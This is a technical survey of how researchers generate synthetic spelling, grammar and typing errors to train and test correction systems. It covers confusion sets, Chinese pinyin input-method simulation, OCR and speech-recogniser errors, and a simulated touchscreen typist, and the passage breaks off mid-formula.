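# Generating realistic synthetic errors to train and test AI systems

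## What an error generator is and how to judge its realism

A synthetic error is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to correct material, usually with a program, such as a misspelling in a clean sentence, a wrong figure in a table or a bug in working code. Researchers make these errors to train systems that find or correct mistakes, and to test systems that must work despite them. A natural error is one that a person, device or program made in ordinary use.

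Researchers generate synthetic errors because usable examples of real ones are scarce. Correct text is easy to collect, but for an error to be usable, someone has to find it and write down what the author meant. Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) add in *Wronging a Right* that language learners and companies may not want to share their writing. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used ten corrected collections in four languages, ranging from 988 to 57,151 sentences. By contrast, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) sampled 10 million sentences of clean English from a public benchmark for *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*.

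The existing collections also differ widely in how often people make mistakes. In the ten that Náplava and colleagues used, the error rate (here the share of faulty words and punctuation marks) ranged from 4.7% in essays by native English students to 22.1% in essays by foreign learners of Czech. Nobody knows the rate for a new group of writers, let alone the mix of mistakes behind it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) surveyed the field in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* and found no agreed definition of a misspelling.

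An error generator is a procedure that turns a correct input into a faulty one. Formally, it is a probability distribution Q(x' | x), which gives the probability that the procedure outputs the faulty version x' for a clean input x. P(x' | x) is the probability that a real writer or device would have turned x into x'. A generator is realistic if Q is close to P. Nobody observes P directly. At best, one has a sample of clean and faulty pairs, and often only the faulty half of each pair.

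Q bundles together three choices: how many errors to make, where to put them and what form each should take. If k is the number of errors and S the set of k places where they fall, then

Q(x' | x) = Σ Q(k | x) · Q(S | k, x) · Q(x' | S, x),

where the sum runs over every k and S that can lead to x', since different edits sometimes give the same result. Most of the ingenuity in this field goes into the last factor, the form. The other two matter just as much to the distribution, and a designer who ignores them has still chosen them, by default.

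### Four families of generator

Take the sentence "They walked past the quiet lake in the morning." Each of the four main families of generator would damage it differently.

| Family | A typical result | What the designer must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | "... the quiet lpke in the morning" | An alphabet and an error rate |
| Confusion sets | "They walked passed the quiet lake ..." | A list of items that people mix up |
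| Process simulation | "... the quiet lske in the morning" | A model, or a working copy, of whatever produces the mistakes |
| Learned generator | "... the quiet lake at the morning" | Pairs of faulty and corrected examples |

Random edits are insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps chosen without regard to how people make mistakes. The sentence has 38 letters, and each could become any of 25 others, so a generator that substitutes exactly one letter at random has 950 possible outputs, each with probability 1/950. "Lske" is a likely slip on an English keyboard, where S sits beside A, but it has the same probability as "lpke", which almost nobody would type.

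A confusion set is a fixed list of items that may be mistaken for one another, such as {past, passed} or {quiet, quite}. Suppose a generator has only those two sets and always makes one error in a sentence containing "past" and "quiet", choosing either word with equal probability. It then produces "passed" or "quite" with probability 1/2 each and never makes any other mistake. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014) points out in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* that such lists require either human expertise or a collection of past errors. A rule can replace the expert, for instance by grouping all dictionary words that are one typing slip apart. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Neural Grammatical Error Detection* (2016) describes how to build the lists from error-free text instead, by grouping words that share a part of speech or a dictionary form.

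Process simulation generates errors by running a model of the process that causes them. *Automating rule generation for grammar checkers* (2012) recommends errors that fit the way the text was entered. On a standard keyboard, for example, V should replace C more often than P does. Sometimes researchers can run the real process instead. Namysl and colleagues turned their 10 million clean sentences into images in 90 fonts, distorted the images and had an optical character recognition (OCR) program, Tesseract, read them back. They argue convincingly that researchers often know which machine will make the errors, even though they rarely know the distribution of errors in advance. The same reasoning applies to Chinese typed by sound, where the machine is the software that turns keystrokes into characters.

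Medieval copyists' errors are hard to simulate realistically. *Logion* (2023), a study of machine learning for Greek philology, notes that they depend on the individual scribe, his circumstances and his interest in what he was copying. The project resorted to random edits, replacing one letter per paragraph and keeping the change only if it produced a word that the author used at least ten times. This filter prevents a dictionary from catching the errors, but it doesn't make them resemble a scribe's.

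A learned generator needs only examples of errors, not a theory of how they arise. Kasewa and colleagues took a corpus of corrected exam scripts by learners of English and trained a translation system to turn the correct sentences into the faulty ones. It turned "At the moment I'm in Spain" into "During the moment I'm in Spain", a mistake that few people would think to put on a list. The examples this family needs are scarce, though a modest collection can be used to generate a much larger one. The families can also be combined. Namysl and colleagues used their OCR simulation to produce pairs and then trained a learned generator on those.

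Sperduti and Moreo add a hybrid category, in which a program takes real misspellings from a list and inserts them into clean sentences. In the formula's terms, the form of these errors is natural, but their number and position are artificial. Such test sets are often called "natural", so it helps to check how each one was made.

### Two generators from the 1990s

Spelling researchers first used confusion sets, which are groups of easily confused words, to define the problem of correcting real words used in the wrong place. An ordinary spelling checker looks words up in a list, so it misses the error in "a peace of cake". *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction* (Golding, 1995), a workshop paper, proposed treating every "desert" or "dessert" as possibly the other and using the context to choose between them. Golding took most of his sets from a list headed "Words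 Commonly Confused" at the back of the Random House dictionary. *Combining Trigram-based and Feature-based Methods for Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction* (Golding and Schabes, 1996) used 18 sets, again largely from that list, with a few typing errors such as {begin, being} added. Training required no examples of errors, because every "peace" in well-edited text is an example of where "peace" belongs.

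Golding and Schabes did need mistakes, however, to compare their program with the grammar checker in Microsoft Word. They used the sets as an error generator, replacing each correct occurrence of a word with every other member of its set in turn. On {their, there, they're}, their program left 99.4% of correct uses unchanged and repaired 87.6% of the corrupted ones, compared with 98.8% and 59.8% for Word. They did not combine the two scores because the right weighting depends on how accurately the user types. That was wise, because the corrupted set had at least one error for every correct use, and no user makes errors that often.

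Three years after Golding's paper, Agirre, Gojenola and colleagues, in *Towards a single proposal in spelling correction*, tried a very simple error generator and then checked it. Their program, antispell, applied Damerau's rules for elementary typing errors at random, adding, dropping or replacing one letter or swapping two neighbouring letters. They ran it eight times over the same 505 sentences, making about one error per 20 words. They used half of the damaged copies to choose the best way of picking a single correction from the several that a spelling checker offers. They used the other half as a test set, along with magazine text containing 369 genuine misspellings.

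Where the checker offered more than one correction, the best method kept the right one in 83.6% of the artificial cases and 70.3% of the genuine ones. The genuine cases should, if anything, have been easier, since a blind guess was right 29.8% of the time on them and 23.7% on the artificial ones. Agirre and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. The magazine texts were only about 50 words long, which left little data for a method that counts words within the document. The general word frequencies came from American English, while the texts came from a British collection. The generator, antispell, had also put errors in frequent, mostly short words too often. Only this last reason is a fault of the generator, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the others. The same method still performed best on both artificial and genuine errors.

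### Precision, recall and F1

Most of the later results use precision, recall and F1. Suppose a text contains 10 wrong words, and a checker flags 12 words, of which 8 are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of wrong items that the checker flags, 8/10 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

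Researchers who study grammatical errors prefer a variant, F0.5, which gives more weight to precision because false alarms annoy writers. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017) traces that preference to a 2014 competition. The checker above would have an F0.5 of 0.69.

### Four tests of realism

The most direct test compares how often each type of error occurs in generated and real text. Kasewa and colleagues compared samples of their generated errors with the errors in the exam scripts. Spelling mistakes made up 11% of the real errors and between 1% and 4% of the generated ones, depending on how they sampled the output. The generator had seen only the misspellings in its training scripts, and those words seldom appeared again in new text. Among errors that they could assign to a part of speech, nouns accounted for 13% of the real ones and at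 least 35% of the generated ones.

The same check applies to the number of errors per sentence. In the OCR output of Namysl and colleagues, many sentences had no errors and a few were barely legible, while simple generators spread errors evenly, giving a bell-shaped curve around the average. Náplava and colleagues guard against this by drawing an error rate for each sentence before choosing the error types. They also found that the performance of language software depended far more on the amount of error than on the mix of types. All their mixes came from real corpora, so the finding doesn't justify using arbitrary ones. There were also exceptions. Wrong capital letters, for example, were especially harmful to software that finds names.

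Coverage is the share of natural errors that a generator can produce at all, meaning that Q(x' | x) is above zero. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measures it by sampling. The experimenters took faulty reasoning by a language model, cut it off just before the first wrong step, and drew 10,000 synthetic errors for that spot. The model's own error was nearly always among them. This test is slightly stricter than the definition, since an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in such a sample only about 63% of the time. High coverage is easy to achieve and does not make a generator realistic. Random edits can produce every one-letter typo, but they also produce a great many that nobody makes. Gaps in coverage do hurt, however. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* reports that combining two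 learned generators that made different types of mistake substantially improved error detection.

People can also judge whether generated errors look real. Kasewa and colleagues mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 real faulty ones and asked an evaluator to pick out the fakes. The evaluator's best F1 score was 39.39%, which the researchers took as a sign that the errors mostly passed for human. That score should be read with caution, because marking all 100 sentences as fake would have scored 66.7%.

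The score means little without that baseline. The evaluator was told to name a fake only with high confidence and flagged only 16 sentences, 13 of them correctly, so much of the low F1 reflects caution. *CLFEC* (2026), a dataset of errors in Chinese professional writing, has a better design because it includes real errors as a control group. Two annotators each judged 71.5% of 200 constructed errors to be natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of 200 real ones. People evidently take a fair number of genuine mistakes for fakes, so the gap between the two groups is the useful figure. However, judges see errors one at a time, so a generator that kept making the same plausible mistake would pass.

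The remaining test is to train a system on synthetic errors and measure it on natural ones. When Kasewa and colleagues added generated errors to their training data, their best detector's F0.5 score rose from 48.2% to 55.6% on exam scripts, and from 17.4% to 28.3% on one set of corrections to essays of a different style. It improved even though the generator had got the share of spelling mistakes badly wrong. *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019) reports more mixed results. Some of its generated errors were bizarre ("not much better" became "not much downward"). Two kinds of model still improved when trained on them, but models built around syntax got substantially worse.

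For training, this is the strictest of the four tests because it measures whether the errors serve their purpose. Training lowers a system's average loss under Q, but users are affected by its loss under P. A system can lower its loss under Q by learning quirks of the generator that no natural error shares, and these quirks may not show up in a frequency table or be noticed by a human judge. For example, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports that training did not elicit self-correction in the reasoning experiment, despite nearly full coverage.

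The test should compare a generator with cruder ones as well as with no generator. Namysl and colleagues did this for software that finds names in OCR output. Trained without errors, the software reached an F1 of 84.7%. Training with random edits raised this to 88.0%, with a table of how often the OCR program mistakes each character for another to 88.6%, and with the learned generator to 89.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any errors in training. The test errors came from running OCR on rendered text, so the test was itself a simulation. Náplava and colleagues tested on authentic text, using 2,223 sentences that Czech users had typed into a translation website. Training on synthetic errors raised the translation score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 43.3 to 47.0, but lowered it by 0.4 points on corrected versions of the same sentences.

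A benchmark also needs the right proportion of each error type, even if every individual error is realistic, because its score is an average weighted by how often each type occurs. For example, a detector might catch 90% of spelling mistakes and 40% of grammatical ones. Its recall would be 80% on a benchmark with four spelling mistakes for every grammatical one, and 50% if the proportions were reversed.

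The overall error rate also distorts precision. Wilcox-O'Hearn ran one detector, with the same settings, on text with an error in about 1 of every 200 words and on text with an error in 1 of every 20. Recall was 0.771 both times, but precision rose from 0.176 on the first text to 0.690 on the second, because there were ten times as many errors to find and almost as many correct words to flag by mistake. A user would see nearly five false alarms for every error correctly flagged in the first text, and fewer than one for every two in the second. Wilcox-O'Hearn still defends artificial errors because they can be produced in unlimited numbers and in any genre, and she treats the choice of generator as a research question in its own right. These results concern average performance on errors that nobody chose, so they do not cover an attacker who picks the worst error available, however rare it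 is.

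## Confusion sets against a simulated input method in Chinese spelling

Chinese spelling allows an unusually direct comparison between types of error generator, because almost all typed Chinese passes through a known kind of program, the input method. Chinese has thousands of characters, too many for each to have its own key, so people type pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, and the input method offers characters with those sounds. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *CSCD-IME*, cite estimates that more than 97% of Chinese people type this way. They used an input method to generate errors and compared these with swaps from a confusion set and with the mistakes of recognition software.

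### How typing by sound limits the errors

A pinyin syllable typed without tone marks can stand for several characters. *PLOME* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports about 430 pronunciations for more than 2,500 common characters, or roughly six characters per sound. The input method therefore uses a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to rank the possible characters and words based on what the typist has already written. The typist then accepts the top candidate or picks another.

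The typist may press the wrong letters, or press the right ones and accept the wrong candidate. Either way, the input method must have offered the incorrect text, which rules out many errors. Hu and colleagues give the example of 错误 (cuòwù, "mistake") misspelt as 错勿, an error from an essay in an older test collection. Both 误 and 勿 are pronounced wù, so a list of sound-alikes would pair them. But 勿 means "do not", and 错勿 is not a word. Someone who types "cuowu" gets 错误, and even someone who enters the two characters separately is unlikely to see 勿 suggested after 错.

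The same software makes other errors more likely. If a typist enters a whole word at once, the input method tends to offer real words, so 旅游 (lǚyóu, "travel") can come out as 驴友 (lǘyǒu, literally "donkey friend"). Neither a reader skimming the sentence nor a program checking words against a dictionary will find anything malformed.

### Natural errors in CSCD-NS

To find out how often such errors occur, Hu and colleagues collected 40,000 sentences from posts by official media accounts on the social network Sina Weibo. Two people annotated each sentence, and 46% contained an error. The researchers renamed the dataset CSCD-NS when they formally published it in 2024. Earlier work had mostly relied on SIGHAN, three datasets from competitions held between 2013 and 2015, which contain essays by teenagers and foreign learners of Chinese.

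In CSCD-NS, 49.4% of the errors are word-level, meaning that the wrong text is itself a valid word or the right text is a name. The average in the SIGHAN essays is 23.3%. In 82.4% of the CSCD-NS errors, the wrong character has exactly the same pinyin as the right one, ignoring tones. Only 2.2% have a dissimilar sound, meaning that the two pinyin spellings differ by more than one letter. Hu and colleagues attribute this low figure to modern input methods, which correct many pinyin typos before the typist sees them.

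The annotation rules probably lowered that figure a little further. When a mistake had several possible corrections, the annotators kept the sentence only if exactly one was close to it in pinyin. Also, no one observed the editors typing. Hu and colleagues inferred that they used pinyin because it is popular, which is reasonable, but some of the text may have been pasted.

The way they chose the sentences matters more. They started with over 8 million, too many to annotate, and used an error detector to discard the 91.2% that looked correct. In a sample of 2,000 discarded sentences, 0.8% contained errors, which implies about 58,000 faulty sentences among all those discarded. The sentences they kept include roughly 320,000 faulty ones, if the annotated ones are typical. On this estimate, the detector missed about one faulty sentence in seven. The detector was trained partly on SIGHAN and partly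 on errors made by recognition software, so the test set may over-represent errors of those kinds, which would help the methods competing with the input-method simulation.

By the same arithmetic, about 5% of the original sentences contained errors, compared with 46% of those in the dataset. As in Wilcox-O'Hearn's experiment, a corrector will therefore raise more false alarms per real error on ordinary posts than its score on CSCD-NS suggests.

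### Swaps from a confusion set

Liu and colleagues trained their corrector, PLOME, to restore characters replaced with the help of a confusion set in 162.1 million sentences of encyclopedia and news text. They selected 15% of the characters and replaced 60% of these with a character of similar sound, 15% with one of similar shape, and 10% with any character from the vocabulary. They left the remaining 15% of the selected characters unchanged so that the model wouldn't learn to change everything.

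Their example sentence is about someone who wants to go to Nanjing tomorrow to see his grandmother. The generator might replace 去 (qù, "go") with 曲 (qǔ, "tune") for its sound, with 丢 (diū, "lose") for its shape, or with the unrelated 浩 (hào, "vast"). The generator makes random replacements because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, confusion sets cover only some of the pairs that writers mix up.

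With these proportions, PLOME's generator alters about 12.75% of all characters. In CSCD-NS, the average sentence has 57 characters, a faulty sentence contains 1.09 wrong characters on average, and about 0.9% of all characters are wrong. PLOME's error rate is therefore roughly fifteen times as high. Dense errors help train a model quickly, but the model has to correct a character while several of its neighbours are also wrong.

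The main weakness of such a list is that it produces word-level errors only occasionally, because most swaps of one sound-alike character for another leave something that isn't a word. Coverage is a smaller problem, since most word-level errors must come from changing a single character. Faulty sentences in CSCD-NS have at least one wrong character and average 1.09, so at most 9% of them can have two or more. A list that pairs 城 with 程, for example, can produce 进程 ("process") for 进城 ("enter the city"), both pronounced jìnchéng.

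PLOME's results are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues trained it and two other models on the real errors in CSCD-NS, then compared their scores on errors with identical pinyin. On character-level errors, PLOME reached an F1 of 77.8%, against 72.8% for BERT, a general-purpose language model that they trained to output the correct character at each position. PLOME's lead shrank to 1.7 points on word-level errors. PLOME and BERT differ in more than their synthetic errors, since PLOME also receives each character's sound and strokes as input.

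### Errors made by recognition software

Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *A Hybrid Approach to Automatic Corpus Generation for Chinese Spelling Check*, used machines' mistakes as spelling errors. For errors based on a character's shape, they took 50,000 newspaper sentences and picked one or two characters in each. They drew each character as a small image, blurred a random part of it and ran the OCR program Tesseract on it. Whenever Tesseract misread the character, they replaced the original in the sentence with the misreading. They blurred only part of each character because Tesseract nearly always misread a fully blurred character as the same wrong one.

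For errors of sound, Wang and colleagues ran the speech recogniser Kaldi on about 140,000 recorded sentences from 400 speakers and kept its transcription errors. This is process simulation in a loose sense, since the errors come from a real process but not the one that causes typing errors. The method relies on recognition software confusing roughly the same characters as people do.

The recognisers also made mistakes that no person would. Tesseract read 领 (lǐng, "lead") as 铈 (shì, the metal cerium), which looks quite different. To remove such cases, Wang and colleagues compared the characters stroke by stroke and rejected pairs that differed too much. In the speech output, they rejected any sentence whose length had changed or that had more than two wrong characters, and they required each wrong character to match the right one's pronunciation in everything but tone. This left 80,000 faulty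 sentences, half from each recogniser.

This collection contained between 74.1% and 84.2% of the distinct errors in the three SIGHAN test sets. The competition organisers' training data contained between 16.2% and 53.9% of them. A detector trained on 50,000 of the generated sentences beat one trained on the organisers' data in all three years.

However, real errors were more useful per sentence than generated ones. In the 2014 competition, a detector trained on the organisers' 6,527 sentences reached an F1 of 50.6%, compared with 32.9% for one trained on 10,000 generated sentences. Training on generated data gave a higher score only at 40,000 sentences, where F1 reached 57.7%.

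Wang and colleagues describe a natural error that their method cannot generate. A writer used 禁烟 ("forbid smoking") where the context called for 戒烟 ("give up smoking"). The characters 禁 and 戒 look different and sound too different to pass the speech filter. An input method could produce this error because the words' spellings, "jinyan" and "jieyan", differ by one letter.

### The input-method simulation in eight steps

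Hu and colleagues used Google's pinyin input method. IME(c, p) is the ranked list of candidates it offers when the typist enters the pinyin p after the text c. The generator works as follows.

1. Draw the number of errors, k.
2. For each error, draw how the typed pinyin relates to the correct pinyin. It may be the same, a commonly confused spelling such as "chan" for "can", one letter off, or further away.
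3. Draw the size of the unit to damage, a word or a single character.
4. Pick a unit of that size, w, at random from the sentence.
5. Enter the correct text that comes before w. This is the context c.
6. Enter the pinyin p, correct or altered according to step 2, and read off the list IME(c, p).
7. If the first candidate is w, choose the second or third candidate at random. Otherwise take the first.
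8. Put the chosen candidate in place of w, and keep the result only if a separate language model finds it sufficiently less probable than the original.

In a product description that called something simple, fashionable and moderate in style (简约时尚的风格适中的), the simulator replaced 适中 (shìzhōng, "moderate") with 始终 (shǐzhōng, "throughout"). It must have sampled a word-level error with the same pinyin. It then gave the input method the preceding text and the pinyin, IME(简约时尚的风格, shizhong), and chose 始终 from the candidates. The simulator took 始终 directly if the input method ranked it first, or from second or third place if the correct word ranked first.

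The other generators produced less plausible errors in the same sentence. The recogniser data had 是中的, where 是 (shì) means "is", and the confusion set gave 誓中的, where 誓 (shì) means "vow". Both replacements sound right, but neither 是中 nor 誓中 is a word that fits there.

Step 7 simulates a typist who accepts the top candidate without looking or picks the wrong one from the menu, but it doesn't model the finger movements, vision or memory behind those slips. Nobody measured how often people choose the second candidate rather than the third.

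Step 8 is necessary because a replacement may also be correct Chinese. In a sentence about an extremely cruel year, the simulator replaced 残酷 ("cruel") with 惨苦 ("wretched"), and Hu and colleagues note that the resulting sentence may be correct. Training a model on correct sentences labelled as errors would teach it to change text that needs no correction.

The filter uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of N units it is

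PPL(x) = P(x)^(−1/N),

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. The generator keeps a faulty version x' only if

(PPL(x') − PPL(x)) / PPL(x) > δ.

If the replacement doesn't change N, this is the same as requiring P(x)/P(x') > (1 + δ)^N. At δ = 0, the original only has to be more probable than the faulty version. In a sentence of 50 units, it must be about 9,000 times more probable at δ = 0.2 and more than 600 million times more probable at δ = 0.5. A high threshold therefore keeps only glaring errors and is harder to pass in longer sentences.

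The input method favours candidates that suit the text so far, while the filter rejects those that suit the sentence as well as the original did. The remaining candidates are plausible but wrong, like typing errors that an editor overlooked. The filter loses some coverage, because at δ = 0 the generator can never produce a real mistake that makes the sentence more probable under the language model.

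### A comparison on the same sentences

For a fair comparison, Hu and colleagues took the correct versions of about 271,000 sentences from the data of Wang and colleagues. They added errors to these once with a confusion set and once with the simulator, and used the original recogniser errors as the third set. They trained BERT and soft-masked BERT, a variant that first estimates where the errors are, either on synthetic errors alone or on synthetic errors followed by the 30,000 real training sentences of CSCD-NS. They tested every model on natural errors. The table gives the character-level F1 for correction, in per cent.

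| Source of synthetic errors | BERT, synthetic only | BERT, then real | Soft-masked BERT, synthetic only | Soft-masked BERT, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.75 | – | 67.62 |
| Confusion set | 19.57 | 64.53 | 15.39 | 67.36 |
| Recognisers | 42.22 | 68.44 | 39.50 | 71.26 |
| Input method | 46.71 | 70.41 | 53.84 | 72.72 |

The simulator scored highest in every column. The top row comes from Hu and colleagues' benchmark and the others from their comparison of generators, but they are still useful to compare. Compared with using no synthetic errors, errors from the confusion set lowered the score by 1.2 points for BERT and 0.3 for the variant. The recogniser errors raised the scores by 2.7 and 3.6 points, and the simulated errors by 4.7 and 5.1. When the models were also trained on real errors, the simulator's advantage over the recognisers was only 1.5 to 2 points, much less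 than the scores without real data would suggest.

The simulated errors helped BERT choose better corrections but not detect more wrong characters. Its detection F1 was 74.2% without synthetic errors and 73.1% with the simulated ones, and the other two sources lowered it further. The variant improved at both correction and detection, with its detection F1 rising from 73.7% to 75.4%.

One number in the table is doubtful. For soft-masked BERT trained only on simulated errors, Hu and colleagues report 53.84% in the main comparison but 40.81% in a later one that seems to describe the same run. BERT's score is 46.71% in both. If the lower figure is right, soft-masked BERT's gain from training on simulated errors instead of recogniser errors falls from 14 points to about one.

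The recogniser set is usually called "speech errors", but it almost certainly includes misread images as well. One example has 其 (qí, "its") in place of 且 (qiě, "and"). The speech filter would have rejected that pair because their pronunciations differ in more than tone, but the characters look similar. Misread images are a poor guide to errors in pinyin typing, where similar shapes matter only if the sounds also match. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that speech errors alone made better training data than OCR errors alone on the SIGHAN essays, so a set made purely from speech might have come closer to the simulator.

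With more data, the simulated errors helped considerably more. Hu and colleagues generated 2 million faulty sentences, called LCSTS-IME-2M, and trained models on them before training on the real errors. BERT rose from 65.8% to 75.6%, soft-masked BERT from 67.6% to 76.4% and PLOME from 66.8% to 76.6%. PLOME improved this much even though it had already trained on its own confusion-set errors in 162.1 million sentences, which had left it only a point ahead of plain BERT. Detection also improved this time, from 74.2% to 78.8% for BERT.

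The order of training mattered. When Hu and colleagues mixed the 2 million synthetic sentences with the real ones instead of training on the synthetic ones first, BERT reached only 71.6%. Its precision was 68.5% rather than 78.8%, so it proposed many more wrong changes. Training on real errors last evidently lets a model unlearn some of the generator's peculiarities.

### How much of the gain comes from the input method

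Hu and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to its better fit to the real error distribution. Their experiments show that several other differences also contributed, including the filter. They regenerated the simulated data with different filter thresholds and trained BERT on each version, using no real errors.

| Threshold δ | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40.91 | 41.2 | 40.7 |
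| −20% | 46.66 | 44.5 | 49.0 |
| 0% | 46.71 | 49.7 | 44.1 |
| 20% | 34.76 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| 50% | 16.12 | 57.5 | 9.4 |

Without the perplexity filter, the simulated errors score 40.91%, below the 42.22% of the recogniser errors, which had been checked for shape and sound but not filtered by perplexity. BERT's advantage in the synthetic-only comparison therefore depends on the filter, which has nothing to do with typing and would work equally well on any other generator's output. At the other extreme, a threshold of 50% brings the score below that of the confusion set. Most of the changes made by a model trained only on glaring errors are correct, but it misses nine errors in ten.

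The choice of clean text mattered even more. Hu and colleagues drew another 271,000 simulated sentences from LCSTS-IME-2M, whose clean sentences come from the same Weibo posts as the test set. BERT trained on these alone scored 56.56%, almost 10 points more than with simulated errors in Wang and colleagues' sentences, and over twice the gap between the simulator and the recognisers. On a fixed budget, finding clean text that resembles the target is a better first step than working on the generator.

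Calibration is harder to separate, because Hu and colleagues knew both which machine makes the errors and a good deal about how those errors are distributed. They took the frequencies for the number of errors, the kind of pinyin slip and the size of the unit from the annotated errors in CSCD-NS, apparently including its test portion. In the formula for Q(x' | x), the number of errors and part of their form came from the annotated data, the positions were chosen at random, and the input method only filled in the final characters.

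The designers set several of the error-type proportions in advance. These proportions reveal very little about the test answers, so this is a minor problem, but it weakens the claim that the process produces realistic errors by itself. It also makes the comparison of error types, in which the simulated set came closest to CSCD-NS, weak evidence of realism.

Wang and colleagues built their set four years before CSCD-NS appeared, so they could not match its error frequencies. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they drew the confusion-set errors, but they report that the mix of types is far from the real one, which suggests that they did not calibrate it. The comparison therefore changes both the process that makes the errors and how often each type occurs. It shows that a calibrated, filtered simulation beats an apparently uncalibrated list, but not how much of the difference a calibrated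 list would make up.

The missing control would be simple to build. A dictionary can supply words with the same pinyin, a program can choose among them using the frequencies from CSCD-NS, and the same perplexity filter can remove the harmless ones. Any remaining gap would show what the input method's use of context adds. Calibration also takes little effort compared with training a learned generator. With 400 annotated errors, an estimate of 49.4% for the share of word-level errors would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

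Simulated errors can match natural ones in the chosen frequencies and still differ in other ways. Every whole-word error that Hu and colleagues print, such as 始终 for 适中 or 机器 ("machine") for 极其 ("extremely"), changes both characters of the word, whereas at most 9% of faulty sentences in the natural data have more than one wrong character. These few examples can't establish that the simulator makes too many double changes. But the researchers compared errors by pinyin and by type of word, and neither classification would show such an excess.

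### Typing habits outside the simulation

The simulator is built for people who type the full pinyin on an ordinary keyboard. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover abbreviated pinyin, where the typist enters only the first letter of each syllable, or the nine-key layout on phones, where one key stands for several letters. Both make the input more ambiguous. When someone types "sz" for "shizhong", the input method offers words whose syllables begin with those letters, so the wrong candidates need not sound like the right one. Abbreviation would therefore produce errors classed as dissimilar in sound, which made up only 2.2% of the sample from media editors. The share may well be higher in messages people write on phones.

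A typist may also send the pinyin without converting it to characters. In *Towards More Realistic Chinese Spell Checking*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this error, with sentences such as 今天tian气zhen不错 ("the weather is really nice today"), in which two characters are still in pinyin. They argue that such mixtures are common in search queries and chat. Their generator selects 6% of the Chinese characters and turns each into pinyin. With equal probability, it leaves the pinyin whole, cuts it to its first letter or misspells it with a random edit. Of the misspellings, 40% are substitutions, 20% insertions, 20% deletions and 20% swaps.

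This brings random edits back into a field that had moved towards simulation. It covers errors that Hu and colleagues' simulator never makes, but its designers chose the error frequencies. The source texts contained no stray pinyin, so the benchmark can't show whether 6% is close to the rate in people's writing.

### Error generation for large language models

Newer correctors use language models far larger than BERT, and two recent ones take different approaches to errors. *CEC-Zero* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept the perturbation list. Its generator swaps characters of the same sound, swaps characters of similar shape, adds or removes a component of a character, splits a character in two, or inserts a stray symbol, each with a probability of 20%. It takes the swaps from lookup tables and uses no input method. A language model then proposes several corrections for each damaged sentence,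 and training rewards those that are close to the clean original and agree with one another.

Equal probabilities are far from the pattern in typed text, where more than four in five errors have the same pinyin as the intended text. Lin and colleagues tested other settings and found that raising the share of sound-alikes above 30% hurt performance, but that result is an average over nine test sets, some of which are very different from CSCD-NS. In their own customer-service messages, only 7% of the errors are plain sound-alikes, while half involve extra or missing strokes. One message has 釿瀜公司 for 金融公司 ("finance company"), with an extra component in each of the first two characters. This looks more like an attempt to disguise the words than a typing accident.

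CEC-Zero reports an F1 of 79.7% on CSCD-NS for its 32-billion-parameter model, counting a sentence as right only if every correction in it is right. PLOME, with 123 million parameters, had reached 74.4% on the same kind of measure after training on LCSTS-IME-2M and real errors. At face value, a large model trained on crude errors outperforms a small one trained on realistic errors.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Lin and colleagues say the CSCD-NS training set has 27.4 million sentences, but it has 30,000. They report identical scores for two unrelated models, GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B, on seven of the nine test sets, and the same average. Their printed code for splitting a character only inserts a space, which a later line is supposed to remove. If they ran the code as printed, about a fifth of their training examples did not contain the intended error.

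Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *CSRP*, reused existing spelling errors rather than generating new ones. For the supervised part of their training, they combined 251,000 sentences of recogniser errors from Wang and colleagues (2018) with real errors from CSCD-NS and several collections of grammatical mistakes. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% on CSCD-NS, which they present as a large improvement on the 25.5% they list for BERT. But BERT scored 65.8% on the same kind of measure in Hu and colleagues' experiment, after training only on the real errors in CSCD-NS. The 25.5% probably describes a BERT that had not been trained on that data.

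One of these systems relies on a perturbation list, and the other on old recogniser errors plus real ones. Neither simulates typing, though two systems are too few to show what the field does. Their scores also don't show whether simulation still improves results with a large model. Testing that would require training the same model once on listed errors and once on simulated ones, with the same clean sentences, error frequencies and filter.

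## A simulated typist with eyes, fingers and memory

Hu and colleagues ran real typing software but drew the typist's own slips from a table of frequencies. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, simulated the typist instead. Their program, Typoist, copies a given phrase on a phone keyboard and outputs the finished text and the time and place of every tap and glance. Errors appear because the simulated finger is inaccurate, the memory fades and the eyes can look at only one place at a time, not because the program inserts typos from a list.

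The errors take the same four forms as random edits: insertions, omissions (missing letters), substitutions and transpositions (swapped neighbours).

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Shi and colleagues sort the causes of these errors into three standard categories from psychology. A slip is a movement that misses its target, a lapse is a forgotten step, and a mistake is a wrong decision that the person believes is right. Each cause has its own mechanism with at least one adjustable parameter, so the same program can imitate people with different abilities.

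Most slips come from moving too fast to aim well. The formula for this is

(y − y₀)^(1−a) · (x − x₀)^a = F,

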